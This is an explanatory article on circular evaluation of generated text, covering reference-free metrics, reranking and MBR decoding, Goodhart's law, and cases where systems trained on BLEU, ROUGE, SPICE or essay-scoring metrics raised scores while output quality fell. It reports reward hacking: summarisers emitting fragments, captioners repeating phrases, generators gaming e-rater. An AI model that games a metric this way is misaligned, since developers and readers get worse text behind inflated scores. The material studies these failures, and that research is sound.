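# When an evaluation metric's own best output becomes the standard: circular evaluation of generated text

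## Metrics, references and the highest-scoring output

Developers of programs that write translations, summaries, image captions and answers to questions need to know whether a new version writes better than the old one. They usually check with an evaluation metric, an automatic procedure that scores generated text. For any given input, some text gets the metric's highest possible score. If developers judge systems by the metric alone, that text becomes the standard in practice, regardless of what readers would think of it.

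An evaluation is circular when its standard depends on the same metric or model that shaped the output being judged. For example, a developer might use a metric to pick a program's translations, then cite that metric's scores as evidence that the translations are good. Researchers have studied the problem most in machine translation, but it also occurs in summarisation, essay scoring, search and chatbot ranking.

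### Where the standard comes from

The most direct standard is the opinion of people who read the text. Raters see an output, usually next to the input, and grade it or mark its errors. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) observe in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* that researchers widely regard human evaluation as more convincing than automatic metrics, but that its cost pushes them towards the metrics. A team that compares dozens of versions of a system on thousands of sentences cannot wait for raters each time.

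The older automatic approach still relies on people, but indirectly. Someone writes a correct answer in advance, called a reference, and the metric measures how closely the system's output matches it. Take the French sentence *Il pleut des cordes*, literally "it is raining ropes", which means it is raining hard. A bilingual rater would accept "It is pouring" and "It is raining heavily" and would mark down "It is raining ropes". Suppose the only reference is "It is pouring", and the metric counts shared words. "It is raining heavily" then gets the same score as "It is raining ropes", since each shares only "it is" with the reference. More references would help, but people have to write and check each one. For some tasks, such as replying in a conversation, it is hard even to say what a reference should be.

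A reference-free metric, also called quality estimation or QE, needs only the input and the output. Many of these are learned metrics, meaning that their scoring rule comes from training on data, though some learned metrics also use a reference. One common design is a statistical model trained on past human ratings to predict the rating a person would give a new translation. The metric uses human ratings only during training, so nobody needs to read the new translation. Other designs rely on a second text generator. They score an output by the probability that the second generator assigns to it, or by its similarity to a pseudo-reference, a machine-produced text used in place of a human reference. Ito and colleagues note that this practice has the slightly ironic name "peer" evaluation.

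### The maximiser

Write *x* for the input, *y* for a possible output and M(*x*, *y*) for the score. The maximiser is then

y\* = argmax M(x, y), taken over all possible outputs y,

where "argmax" means the output at which the score is highest, as opposed to the highest score itself. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, give this definition as part of an argument that a reference-free metric is itself a kind of text generator. If outputs have a maximum length there are finitely many of them, so at least one must come top.

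When a metric uses a reference, the score also depends on that reference, and if the metric measures overlap, the reference itself gets the maximum score. The best possible output is then a text that a person wrote, which the system cannot access when it generates its own. Without a reference, the system has everything it needs to compute its score before submitting an output, and its developer can set it to search for the output that scores highest.

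A search for the highest-scoring output never covers every possible text. A vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces allows about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ strings of length twenty, and the score of a finished sentence usually gives little guidance about which words to try next. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) describes the same obstacle in the search for a model's most probable output, and the usual workaround of searching a finite set of candidates. So the "maximiser" people find in practice is the best of the outputs they tried. There may be higher-scoring texts, possibly much stranger ones, that they haven't found.

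### Reranking and MBR decoding

The simplest approximation is reranking, or best-of-n selection, in which the system generates several candidates and keeps the one the metric scores highest. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding also starts from several candidates but uses a metric that needs a reference. Since no human reference is available, the system scores each candidate using the others as pseudo-references and keeps the one with the highest average score. The table shows both methods on the French sentence, with invented numbers.

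| Candidate | Reference-free score | Similarity to each of the other two | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining ropes. | 0.86 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.50 |
| It is pouring. | 0.81 | 0.40 and 0.70 | 0.55 |
| It is raining heavily. | 0.79 | 0.60 and 0.70 | 0.65 |

Reranking keeps "It is raining ropes" because this hypothetical metric overrates literal translations. MBR decoding keeps "It is raining heavily", which shares words with one of the other two candidates and meaning with the other.

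Ohashi, Honda and colleagues (2024), in *On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding*, write the MBR rule as

y\* = argmax (1/|R′|) Σ u(y, r′),

where R′ is the set of pseudo-references, r′ runs through them and u is the similarity metric. The "risk" in the name is expected error, and the candidate with the highest expected similarity is also the one with the lowest risk. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, contrast this with the more familiar choice of the single most probable output, and report that MBR decoding reliably adds several points across metrics on a wide variety of tasks.

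The rule works only to the extent that the model's samples resemble the translations competent people would produce. If two of the three candidates had mentioned ropes, each would have counted as support for the other, and the rule would probably have chosen one of them.

Ohashi and colleagues also used the same metric for selection and grading. For each of 1,000 sentences, they drew 100 candidates and 100 pseudo-references and chose a translation using COMET22, a learned translation metric, as the similarity measure. They then graded the chosen translations with COMET22 against human references, which keeps the evaluation from being fully circular. From English to German, the score rose from 86.13 for beam search (a standard method that extends the most probable partial sentences word by word) to 87.82 for the best MBR variant. The study aimed to test whether MBR decoding does better when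 the pseudo-references are closer to the range of translations that people would write. It compared several ways of sampling pseudo-references, all of which had the same advantage from selection with COMET22. The comparison with beam search is less secure, because the beam search output was not chosen with COMET22.

### Why the circle matters

Suppose a cook adjusts a soup until one taster is satisfied, and the restaurant then asks the same taster to grade it. The grade will be high. If the taster has a cold and can hardly taste salt, the soup will be far too salty, but the grade will still be high because the taster's impaired sense of taste affected both the soup and the grade. Any diner who had no part in the cooking would notice the salt immediately.

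Metric scores take very little computation, so developers use them to build systems as well as to compare them. They use reference-free metrics to rerank candidates, to filter out poor training data and as the reward in training. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) uses the term metric interference for cases where the same metric, or a related one, both shapes a system's output and evaluates it. The interference is direct when the metric chooses among finished outputs, as in reranking and MBR decoding. It is indirect when the metric has affected the model's weights through the choice of training data or the training signal. The paper conjectures that direct interference distorts evaluation more.

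### Goodhart's law

The general principle comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, worked on estimating how much money the British public would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for replacing direct limits on lending with changes in interest rates. It broke down within a couple of years. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that similar relationships were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always in the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Australia, he wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

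The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote this in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article on audit in British universities, drawing on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin.

Neither wording explains why the measure fails. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, of which two need nothing more than selection on a score. (The others involve intervening in the causes of the score, or dealing with people who have goals of their own.)

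Regressional Goodhart results from ordinary error. If a score equals true quality plus noise, picking the highest score selects for both high quality and high noise, so the quality is predictably lower than the score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with basketball ability, but the tallest person available is unlikely to be the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact metric.

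Extremal Goodhart happens when selection picks outputs outside the range in which anyone checked the metric. A wind gauge may be accurate up to the speed its makers designed for but read too low above it, so that measured wind speed no longer tracks damage in the storms that matter most. For generated text, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in a metric's training data, the metric may keep rewarding length far past the point where extra words help.

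### The best of 100

We can estimate the effect of regressional Goodhart alone with a simple model. Each candidate text has a true quality G, and the metric gives it the score M = G + E, where E is an error unrelated to G. G and E both follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), so an average candidate has quality 0. A system generates 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest M.

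The variances of independent quantities add, so M has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, about 1.414. The table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives about 2.508 as the average for the largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. This agrees with *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), which gives the average distance between the smallest and largest of 100 draws as 5.015, twice as much. The winner's score therefore averages 1.414 × 2.508, or about 3.55.

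On average, half of this gain is real, because G and E have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way. True quality has risen by about 1.77, and the remaining 1.77 is error that the selection picked out. More generally, the real share of the gain is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* proves for normal distributions.

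| Candidates | Gain shown by the metric | Gain in true quality | Gain if a perfect judge had chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

The text did improve. A quality of 1.77 beats about 96 per cent of candidates, and even a perfect judge choosing from the same 100 would have reached only 2.51. But the reported number is twice the true gain. A developer who knew both variances could correct this by halving the reported number, and *Embedded Agency* therefore treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat. Developers seldom know the variance of the error, though, because measuring it takes many human judgments of the quality that the metric stands in for.

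A worse metric can also look better. If the standard deviation of the error doubles, the metric shows a gain of 5.61, while true quality rises by only 1.12.

Grading the winner with a second metric helps if the second metric makes different mistakes. If its errors were unrelated to those of the metric that chose the winner, it would give the winner the correct score of 1.77 on average. If the two metrics' errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would give 2.66 on average. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) describes a precaution of this sort, in which one QE model chose the translations and five other metrics graded them. Human raters also graded the English to Japanese translations.

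In this simple model, a higher score always goes with higher expected quality. So if people like the outputs less as the score rises, normal, independent regressional error cannot be the whole explanation. Extremal Goodhart may contribute, as may error that is usually small but occasionally enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the same equation and proves that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. With normal error, the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers weakens extremely slowly. If very large errors are common enough compared with very high quality, the correlation turns negative. A good score is then still evidence of a good text, but an extremely high score mostly indicates a very large error, and expected quality falls back towards the average.

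If the metric's error is independent of quality, the expected quality of the top-scoring text is at least average, because a better text always has at least as good a chance of scoring highest as a worse one. Choosing the top scorer can be worse than picking at random only if the error depends on quality and the largest overestimates fall on bad texts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the error averages zero at every level of quality but the expected quality of the top scorers still falls without limit.

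## BLEU, ROUGE, CIDEr and automated essay scores: early systems built to raise a score

Around 2003, developers began to adjust translation systems automatically to raise a metric's score, and developers of summarisation and image captioning systems later did the same. Most of the metrics simply counted the words that an output shared with a human reference. Several teams also asked people to rate the results, so their papers show how closely quality tracked the score.

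### BLEU and word overlap

BLEU, which researchers at IBM introduced in 2002, compares a translation with one or more references by counting shared n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, work through a real system's sentence about a prisoner boarding a plane. It begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and ends "which will to Miami, Florida". If punctuation marks count as words, the sentence has 18 words, of which 15 match the four references. So do 10 of its 17 two-word runs, 5 of its 16 three-word runs and 3 of its 15 four-word runs. BLEU multiplies the four fractions and takes the fourth root:

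(0.83 × 0.59 × 0.31 × 0.20)^(1/4) ≈ 0.42

A further factor, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of output that is shorter than the references. Without it, a system could score well by offering only the few words it was sure of. This sentence is as long as the closest reference, so its score stays at 0.42. An exact copy of a reference scores 1. (Papers usually multiply BLEU by 100, and the figures below follow that habit.)

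Some very bad sentences also get the same score. BLEU ignores the order of the matching runs, so cutting the sentence between neighbouring words that don't appear together in a reference, then shuffling the pieces, doesn't lower its score. One shuffled version begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm". The sentence can be cut into eight such pieces, which gives 8! = 40,320 orders, all scoring at least as high as the original. Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that "black" and "helicopters" could replace "when" and "taken" without changing the score, because "when" and "taken" match nothing in the references.

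These examples are constructed, and no translation system of the time would have written most of them. But they show how many bad sentences a system could move towards if its developers tuned it to raise BLEU and nothing else constrained it. BLEU was also the score researchers used most. Benjamin Marie, Atsushi Fujita and Raphael Rubino reviewed 769 machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020. According to the trade publication Slator, 98.8 per cent of them reported BLEU, and 74.3 per cent used no other automatic metric.

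### Minimum error rate training

*Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced the standard way to raise BLEU. Translation systems of that period scored each candidate sentence with a weighted sum of features, such as how well its phrases matched the source and how natural it sounded in the target language. Minimum error rate training, or MERT, sets the weights to the values that give the best metric score on a set of sentences with human references.

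Suppose a system has two features and two candidates for one sentence. Candidate A scores −4 for matching the source and −6 for naturalness, and candidate B scores −6 and −5. If the weight on matching is 1 and the weight on naturalness is *w*, the totals are −4 − 6*w* for A and −6 − 5*w* for B. The system picks A if *w* is below 2 and B if it is above 2, so the output, and therefore BLEU, can change only when *w* crosses 2. MERT calculates these crossing points for all the sentences, measures BLEU in each interval between them and keeps the interval with the highest score. It then repeats the search along other directions, changing other weights.

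Any metric can take BLEU's place in this procedure. Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010), in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, tuned a Chinese-to-English system and an Arabic-to-English system to each of more than a dozen metrics, then scored every version with all of them. The table shows some of the Chinese-to-English results. TER counts the edits needed to turn a translation into a reference, so lower is better. METEOR matches words and also accepts synonyms.

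| System tuned to | BLEU | TER | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 31.80 | 76.75 | 43.29 |
| TER | 28.81 | 71.33 | 38.65 |
| METEOR | 30.04 | 84.74 | 44.68 |

Each version does best on the metric it was tuned to. The METEOR version looks like the best of the three on METEOR but a poor system on TER. The pattern holds more for families of metrics than for exact settings. For example, the version tuned to BLEU with runs of up to three words beat the version tuned to runs of up to four on the four-word form of BLEU.

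Och hoped that with this method "improved evaluation measures lead directly to improved machine translation quality". By 2010, studies had found that TER and its extension TERp, which also accepts synonyms and paraphrases, agreed with human judgments better than BLEU did. Cer and colleagues tested whether tuning systems to such measures also produced better translations than tuning them to BLEU. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, compared pairs of translations of 200 Chinese and 200 Arabic sentences. For Chinese, they preferred the BLEU-tuned version to the TERp-tuned one 57.5 per cent of the time. For Arabic, they preferred the BLEU-tuned version to one tuned to a form of METEOR 62 per cent of the time, although METEOR's designers had fitted that form to human rankings.

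Most of the 25 comparisons in the study had no clear winner, and with that many pairs the 57.5 per cent result could be luck. The 62 per cent result is much harder to attribute to chance. It shows that a metric's good agreement with people on existing translations did not guarantee good translations once a system was tuned to that metric, because agreement studies use texts that systems already produce and tuning changes those texts. It doesn't show that BLEU was a good metric.

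BLEU also favoured systems tuned to raise it over a translation edited by people. In a 2005 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, human judges ranked one of seven Arabic-to-English entries first, while BLEU ranked it sixth. Callison-Burch and colleagues explain that English speakers had helped to produce that entry by choosing among automatic translations of each phrase and editing the result. Their version of one sentence had "will not attend" where a reference had "would boycott", and BLEU gives no credit for a paraphrase. The other six entries were all automatic systems of the same type, and most had used MERT with BLEU. Among those six, BLEU accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much meaning the translations preserved. With the edited entry included, the figure fell to 14 per cent.

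### Google's neural translation system

MERT could adjust only a dozen or so weights, but by 2016 developers could train all of a neural network's millions of weights to raise a metric's score. Such a network normally learns by likelihood training, which adjusts the weights to make each word of a human translation more probable given the words before it. In reinforcement learning, the network generates its own translations of whole sentences, a metric scores them against the human translation, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

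*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes how Google's engineers tried both. They trained English-to-French networks first by likelihood and then by reinforcement learning. For the second stage they used a variant of BLEU that behaves better on single sentences, and kept a small likelihood term for stability. People fluent in both languages rated 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Each neural system in the table is a group of eight networks working together.

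| English-to-French translations | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, likelihood training only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, with reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

Reinforcement learning raised BLEU by 0.81 but left the human rating essentially unchanged, down 0.02. By comparison, moving from the phrase-based system to the first neural one raised BLEU by 3.35 and the rating by 0.59, or about 0.18 rating points per point of BLEU. At that rate, the extra 0.81 BLEU should have raised the rating by about 0.14. Training on something very close to BLEU therefore raised the score without visibly improving the translations, unlike the move to a better kind of system.

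The engineers offer two less worrying explanations, that 500 sentences were too few and that 0.81 was too small a gain for raters to notice. Either could be right. But they left reinforcement learning out when they tested the system on Google's own production data, because the result "cast doubt on whether RL improves the real translation quality". They could make that decision only because they had the human ratings. BLEU alone would have favoured keeping the extra training, which had taken about three days on top of the original six.

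### ROUGE and readability

The extra training at Google did no clear harm, but a summarisation experiment the following year had a worse outcome, probably because one version was trained only to raise its score on ROUGE, the usual overlap metric for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with gaps. All three are usually reported as a balance between how much of the output matches the reference and how much of the reference the output covers.

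In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a network to summarise articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. One version used likelihood training alone. A second started from the first version's weights and continued with reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L. For each article, it wrote one summary by drawing words at random according to their probabilities and another by always taking the most probable word. Training made the words of the random summary more probable if it had the higher ROUGE-L score and less probable if it had the lower. A third version combined the ROUGE-L reward with likelihood training.

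For 100 articles, five raters then scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts. They did not know which version had written each one.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

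The version with the best ROUGE scores did worst on both human measures, by more than two and a half points on readability. The printed sample shows why. For an article about the racing driver Jenson Button missing the start of a Grand Prix, the ROUGE-trained summary opens with two good sentences copied almost unchanged from the text, then breaks down into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." and ends with a stray "In" and "And". It scores 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the likelihood version and 44.00 for the mixed one. The fragments probably helped because ROUGE counts a matching word whether or not it belongs to a sentence. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

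The mixed version beat plain likelihood training both on ROUGE and with the raters. Some pressure towards ROUGE therefore improved the summaries, although more pressure made them much worse. Likelihood training kept the mixed version's output close to sentences people write, where shared words are a reasonable sign of a good summary. Without it, the network could produce text where shared words are no longer a reasonable sign of quality, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

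The paper's abstract reports a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 as an improvement over earlier systems, and the next sentence says that human evaluation found its summaries to be of higher quality. These results come from different versions of the system, the score from the ROUGE-only version and the favorable human evaluation from the mixed one.

Later researchers took notice of the ratings. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) leaves the ROUGE-only version out of its comparison table because of that version's poor readability. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) argues that using ROUGE as both reward and evaluation probably amplifies the metric's flaws, so it adds its own human ratings.

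### CIDEr and image captions

In image captioning, machines scored higher than people on the metrics while still writing clearly worse captions. CIDEr, a metric designed for this task, also counts shared n-grams. It compares each caption with several that people wrote for the same image, and gives more weight to n-grams that are rare across the whole collection of captions, so "fire truck" counts for more than "in the". *CIDEr* (2014) suggests that the metric was fairly accurate. With 48 reference captions per image, it agreed with the human consensus 84 per cent of the time about which of two captions was closer to what most people would say, while a person agreed about 90 per cent of the time.

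In 2015 the organisers of a captioning contest on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, entered human captions alongside the machine ones. *Show and Tell* (2016) reports that the human captions came sixth out of 16 on CIDEr, third on METEOR, eleventh on ROUGE and thirteenth on BLEU. According to *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning* (2018), the contest ranking depended on the share of captions that human judges found at least as good as a human one and the share that they took for human work. *SPICE* (2016) reports that the judges put the human captions clearly ahead of every system.

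The likely reason is that people describe the same picture differently. For one photograph of a fire engine, one person wrote "An overhead view shows a fire engine in the street" and the others mentioned ladders, buildings or stop lights. A system that writes "a red fire truck driving down a city street" shares words with nearly all of them. Each person's caption is good but a little unusual, and overlap metrics give a higher score to the system's more typical caption. Most of the contest systems were trained to maximize likelihood, so this gap appeared before developers began training on CIDEr directly.

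*SPICE* proposed a metric to close the gap, which turns each caption into a list of objects, attributes and relations (there is a truck, it is red, it is on a street) and compares the lists. By the usual test, agreement with human judges, it was by far the best metric available. Across the contest entries, its scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the judges' main measure, against 0.53 for METEOR and 0.43 for CIDEr, and it was the only metric that ranked the human captions first.

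Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, then trained a captioning network to maximise SPICE. They used a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each word separately. After each word, the network finishes the caption several times at random, and the average score of the finished captions is the estimate of that word's value. The trained network described the fire engine as "a red double decker bus on a city street on a street with" more buses and more streets, until it reached the length limit. SPICE takes almost no account of grammar, and it did not penalise the repetition.

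They explain that a captioning metric has to give high scores to captions that people consider good and must not give high scores to captions that people consider bad. SPICE met the first condition but not the second. Correlation with human judgments of contest entries is evidence about both conditions, but only for the sort of captions that systems were already writing. Once a network is trained to maximize the score, the second condition matters most, and the only way to check it is to run the training and have people read the resulting captions.

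Liu and colleagues added SPICE and CIDEr together to make SPIDEr, reasoning that CIDEr would penalise broken sentences. They compared three versions of the same network on 492 images, with three raters per caption. Raters accepted 38 per cent of the captions from the version trained on likelihood as "not bad". They accepted significantly more from a version trained on a mixture of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE, and 4 percentage points more again from a version trained on SPIDEr. The mixture version nevertheless scored higher than the SPIDEr version on all the contest metrics, and it outscored the top five systems on the public leaderboard at the time. Raters accepted 87 per cent of human captions, far more than they accepted from any of the three versions.

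Training on a metric improved the captions here, as it had in the mixed summariser. The harm came in choosing between versions, because a developer who relied on the leaderboard would have picked the mixture over SPIDEr and believed that the system had passed human level.

### What the human reference held in place

The networks behind these translations, summaries and captions learned to raise their scores in ways that readers did not always value. But in every case the score compared the output with text a person had written, so the system's own output never became the standard. The human summary of the Button article would have scored 100 on ROUGE-1, twice as much as the fragments. When human captions scored lower than machine captions on CIDEr, both were being compared with other people's captions. Anyone who doubted a score could read the output alongside the reference.

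### Essay scoring

Automated essay scoring worked without reference texts much earlier, because there is no single correct essay to compare a student's work with. Programs that grade student essays date back to 1966. The best-known is e-rater, from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. ETS began using e-rater in 1999 to grade essays on the GMAT, a business school admissions test.

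Early automated essay scoring used simple learned metrics. Trained readers graded a sample of essays, and the program measured features of each one, such as its vocabulary, sentence structure and signs of organisation. A statistical procedure then found the weights that best reproduced the readers' grades. A new essay's score was the weighted sum of its features. Later neural metrics and reward models are far larger, but they also learn from human judgments.

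On ordinary essays this worked well. Burstein and Chodorow, in *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers*, report that e-rater agreed with a human reader about 92 per cent of the time, the same rate at which two human readers agreed with each other. (ETS normally counted grades one point apart on the six-point scale as agreement, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds.)

An invented formula shows why such agreement can mislead. Suppose the grade is 1, plus 0.6 for every hundred words, plus 0.15 for every linking word such as "however" or "therefore", up to a maximum of 6. An essay of 400 words with six linking words gets 1 + 2.4 + 0.9 = 4.3. That may be about right for students who are simply trying to write well, because good writers tend to write more in the time allowed and to connect their points. But if a student pastes in the same essay a second time, the formula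 gives 1 + 4.8 + 1.8 = 7.6, capped at 6, even though a reader would notice the repetition at once.

ETS tested e-rater against people who set out to exploit it. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) told writing experts how the program worked and invited them to write GRE essays that would get a higher or lower grade than they deserved. The gap between e-rater's grades and those of two trained readers showed how far each writer had succeeded. The writers had more success in pushing grades too high than too low. Powers and colleagues presented the results as evidence of how e-rater might fail as the only grader in a high-stakes test. Here people with their own goals searched for high scores, and they needed only a description of how the program worked, not access to its weights.

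Les Perelman, a writing teacher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a persistent critic of these programs, objected to how their makers justified them. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, he argues that matching human grades is not enough to show that a program measures writing ability. To illustrate this, he and a group of students built the BABEL generator in 2014, which takes up to three keywords and produces a grammatical but meaningless essay full of rare words. Perelman reported that several commercial programs, including e-rater in an ETS practice service, gave these essays high marks.

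ETS gave several replies. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) note in *Stumping e-rater* that, because of the 2001 study, later versions of the program flag essays like those that had fooled it. In 2018 ETS researchers described a filter that recognises BABEL's output. Both measures leave the scoring formula unchanged and catch tricks ETS already knows about, so a new trick may work until ETS sees it. The stronger reply is that a trained reader also grades each GRE essay, so nonsense that gets a high mark from e-rater still has to get past a person.

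## Prism-src, COMET-QE and QuestEval: metrics that need no human reference

For translation and summarisation, unlike essay scoring, references are possible but expensive. By 2021 several research groups had built reference-free metrics for these tasks that agreed with human ratings about as well as the overlap metrics did, and sometimes better. Deutsch and colleagues argued that researchers should not use such metrics to measure progress, however good the agreement. They tested the argument on Prism-src and COMET-QE, which score translations, and QuestEval, which scores summaries.

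### A metric as a text generator

A translation program has a scoring function, which takes an input *x* and a possible output *y* and returns a number. It also has a search procedure, such as beam search, which looks for the output with the highest number. A reference-free metric is also a function that takes *x* and *y* and returns a number, so a developer can attach a search procedure to it and generate text.

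Deutsch and colleagues conclude that any contest decided by a reference-free metric would be won by a system that outputs the text the metric scores highest. Entrants could improve their scores by searching better for that text, without learning anything new about translation. The paper adds that such a metric gives an advantage to systems that resemble its own internal model and can give low scores to text that is better than its top-scoring output, including text that people wrote.

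The fact that some output maximises a metric's score is, by itself, very weak evidence against the metric, since even a perfect metric would score the best possible translation highest. A bilingual rater who reads a sentence and grades its translation also turns an input and an output into a number, and few people would object if a system won by always writing what this rater liked best. The argument therefore needs evidence that a program can find high-scoring outputs for actual metrics with little computation, and that those outputs are worse than their scores suggest.

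### How the three metrics work

**Prism-src.** Thompson and Post (2020), in *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing*, trained a single model to translate between 39 languages and then used it to score other systems' translations. The metric runs the model over a finished translation and records the probability that the model gives to each word or word piece, given the source sentence and the pieces before it. The score is the average of the logarithms:

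Prism-src(x, y) = (1/n) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

*n* is the number of pieces, and *t* runs from 1 to *n*. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. With natural logarithms, a score of −0.4 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.67 per piece, and −1.6 to about 0.20. Thompson and Post used no human ratings in training. The metric's model is an ordinary translation program, so Deutsch and colleagues could approximate the highest-scoring output by having the model translate the source sentence with beam search.

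**COMET-QE** is a learned metric, a neural network trained on past human ratings. It scores only finished translations, which makes beam search impractical, so Deutsch and colleagues instead reranked candidates from a strong Facebook translation system.

*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) scores a summary using one model that writes questions and another that answers them. It measures precision by writing questions about the summary, answering them from the article and checking whether the answers match, so invented facts lower the precision. It measures recall by writing questions about the article and checking whether they can be answered from the summary, so leaving out important points lowers the recall. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R).

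QuestEval weights the questions about an article by importance. Suppose an article produces three questions with weights 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the summary clearly answers the first and the last. Recall is then (0.9 + 0.1)/1.5, or about 0.67. If precision is 1, the final score is 0.80. The weights come from a separate model, which Scialom and colleagues trained on news articles and their human summaries, treating a question as important if the human summary answered it. QuestEval therefore depends on human references for training, though it needs none to score a summary of a new article.

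QuestEval was a large improvement over ROUGE-1 by the usual test, correlation with human ratings. Averaged over four aspects of quality, its correlation was 0.335, while ROUGE-1's was 0.118 with one reference summary per article and 0.222 with eleven.

Deutsch and colleagues approximated the summary with the highest possible QuestEval score by selecting sentences from the article itself. Their program repeatedly added whichever sentence raised the score most, until the summary reached a set length. This greedy search can miss the best combination of sentences, but it can easily achieve high precision because the article contains the answers to questions about its own sentences.

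### What the searches found

The researchers compared these outputs with those of the systems entered in the 2019 contest at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, and with those of summarisation systems in two public collections, one covering 16 systems and the other 25. The optimised outputs got the highest score in every language pair and in both collections. From German to English, the best contest entry scored 0.347 on COMET-QE, and the reranked translations scored 0.478.

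The same outputs ranked lower on other metrics. The Prism-src maximisers were about average among the contest entries on BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a human reference. The greedy QuestEval summaries were among the worst on ROUGE-2 in one of the two collections.

One of the German sentences, "Doch er ist nicht krank, er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater", means that the man isn't ill but has a bad hangover. *Kater* can mean either a hangover or a tomcat, and the Prism-src maximiser translates the second clause as "he has only one powerful cat". Its output scores −0.4, while the correct human translation scores −1.6. In a sentence about football, the maximiser translates the idiom *mit Mann und Maus*, roughly "with everything we had", as "with man and mouse". This output also scores −0.4, against −4.8 for the human version, which rephrases the sentence freely. A model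 that predicts one word at a time usually gives free rephrasing a low probability, even when the rephrasing is good.

Human references generally scored poorly. On Prism-src, only one German-to-English contest entry scored below them, and on QuestEval, nearly all the summarisation systems scored above the human summaries. The pattern was weaker with COMET-QE. Deutsch and colleagues suspect this is because COMET-QE was trained on human ratings, including ratings of human translations. Prism-src and QuestEval contain models trained on the same sort of translations and summaries as the systems they score, and models with similar training tend to behave similarly.

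A weakness of the study is that nobody rated the optimised outputs. Deutsch and colleagues explain that a fair comparison would have required rating all the other systems' outputs again, at prohibitive cost. BLEURT and ROUGE are imperfect substitutes because they can give good text a low score when it differs from the reference. Thompson and Post tested the translation quality of the model behind Prism-src and found it 6.8 BLEU points behind the best 2019 entry from English to German and about 19 points behind from Chinese to English. Its beam search output is therefore probably mediocre, although this evidence also comes from an overlap metric.

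More direct evidence comes from *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026), a project to make pseudo-references for WMT's translation contest. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, mostly from English, and the team first chose a translation of each document by combining the rankings of two newer reference-free metrics, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi. A language-identification program then flagged 154 of the chosen translations as in the wrong language, though nine of these were false alarms in which it mistook Indonesian for Malay. Of the 198 translations meant to be in Kazakh, 54 were in another language, nearly always Russian. The wrong-language text was mostly fluent, and neither metric penalised it enough to keep it from being chosen.

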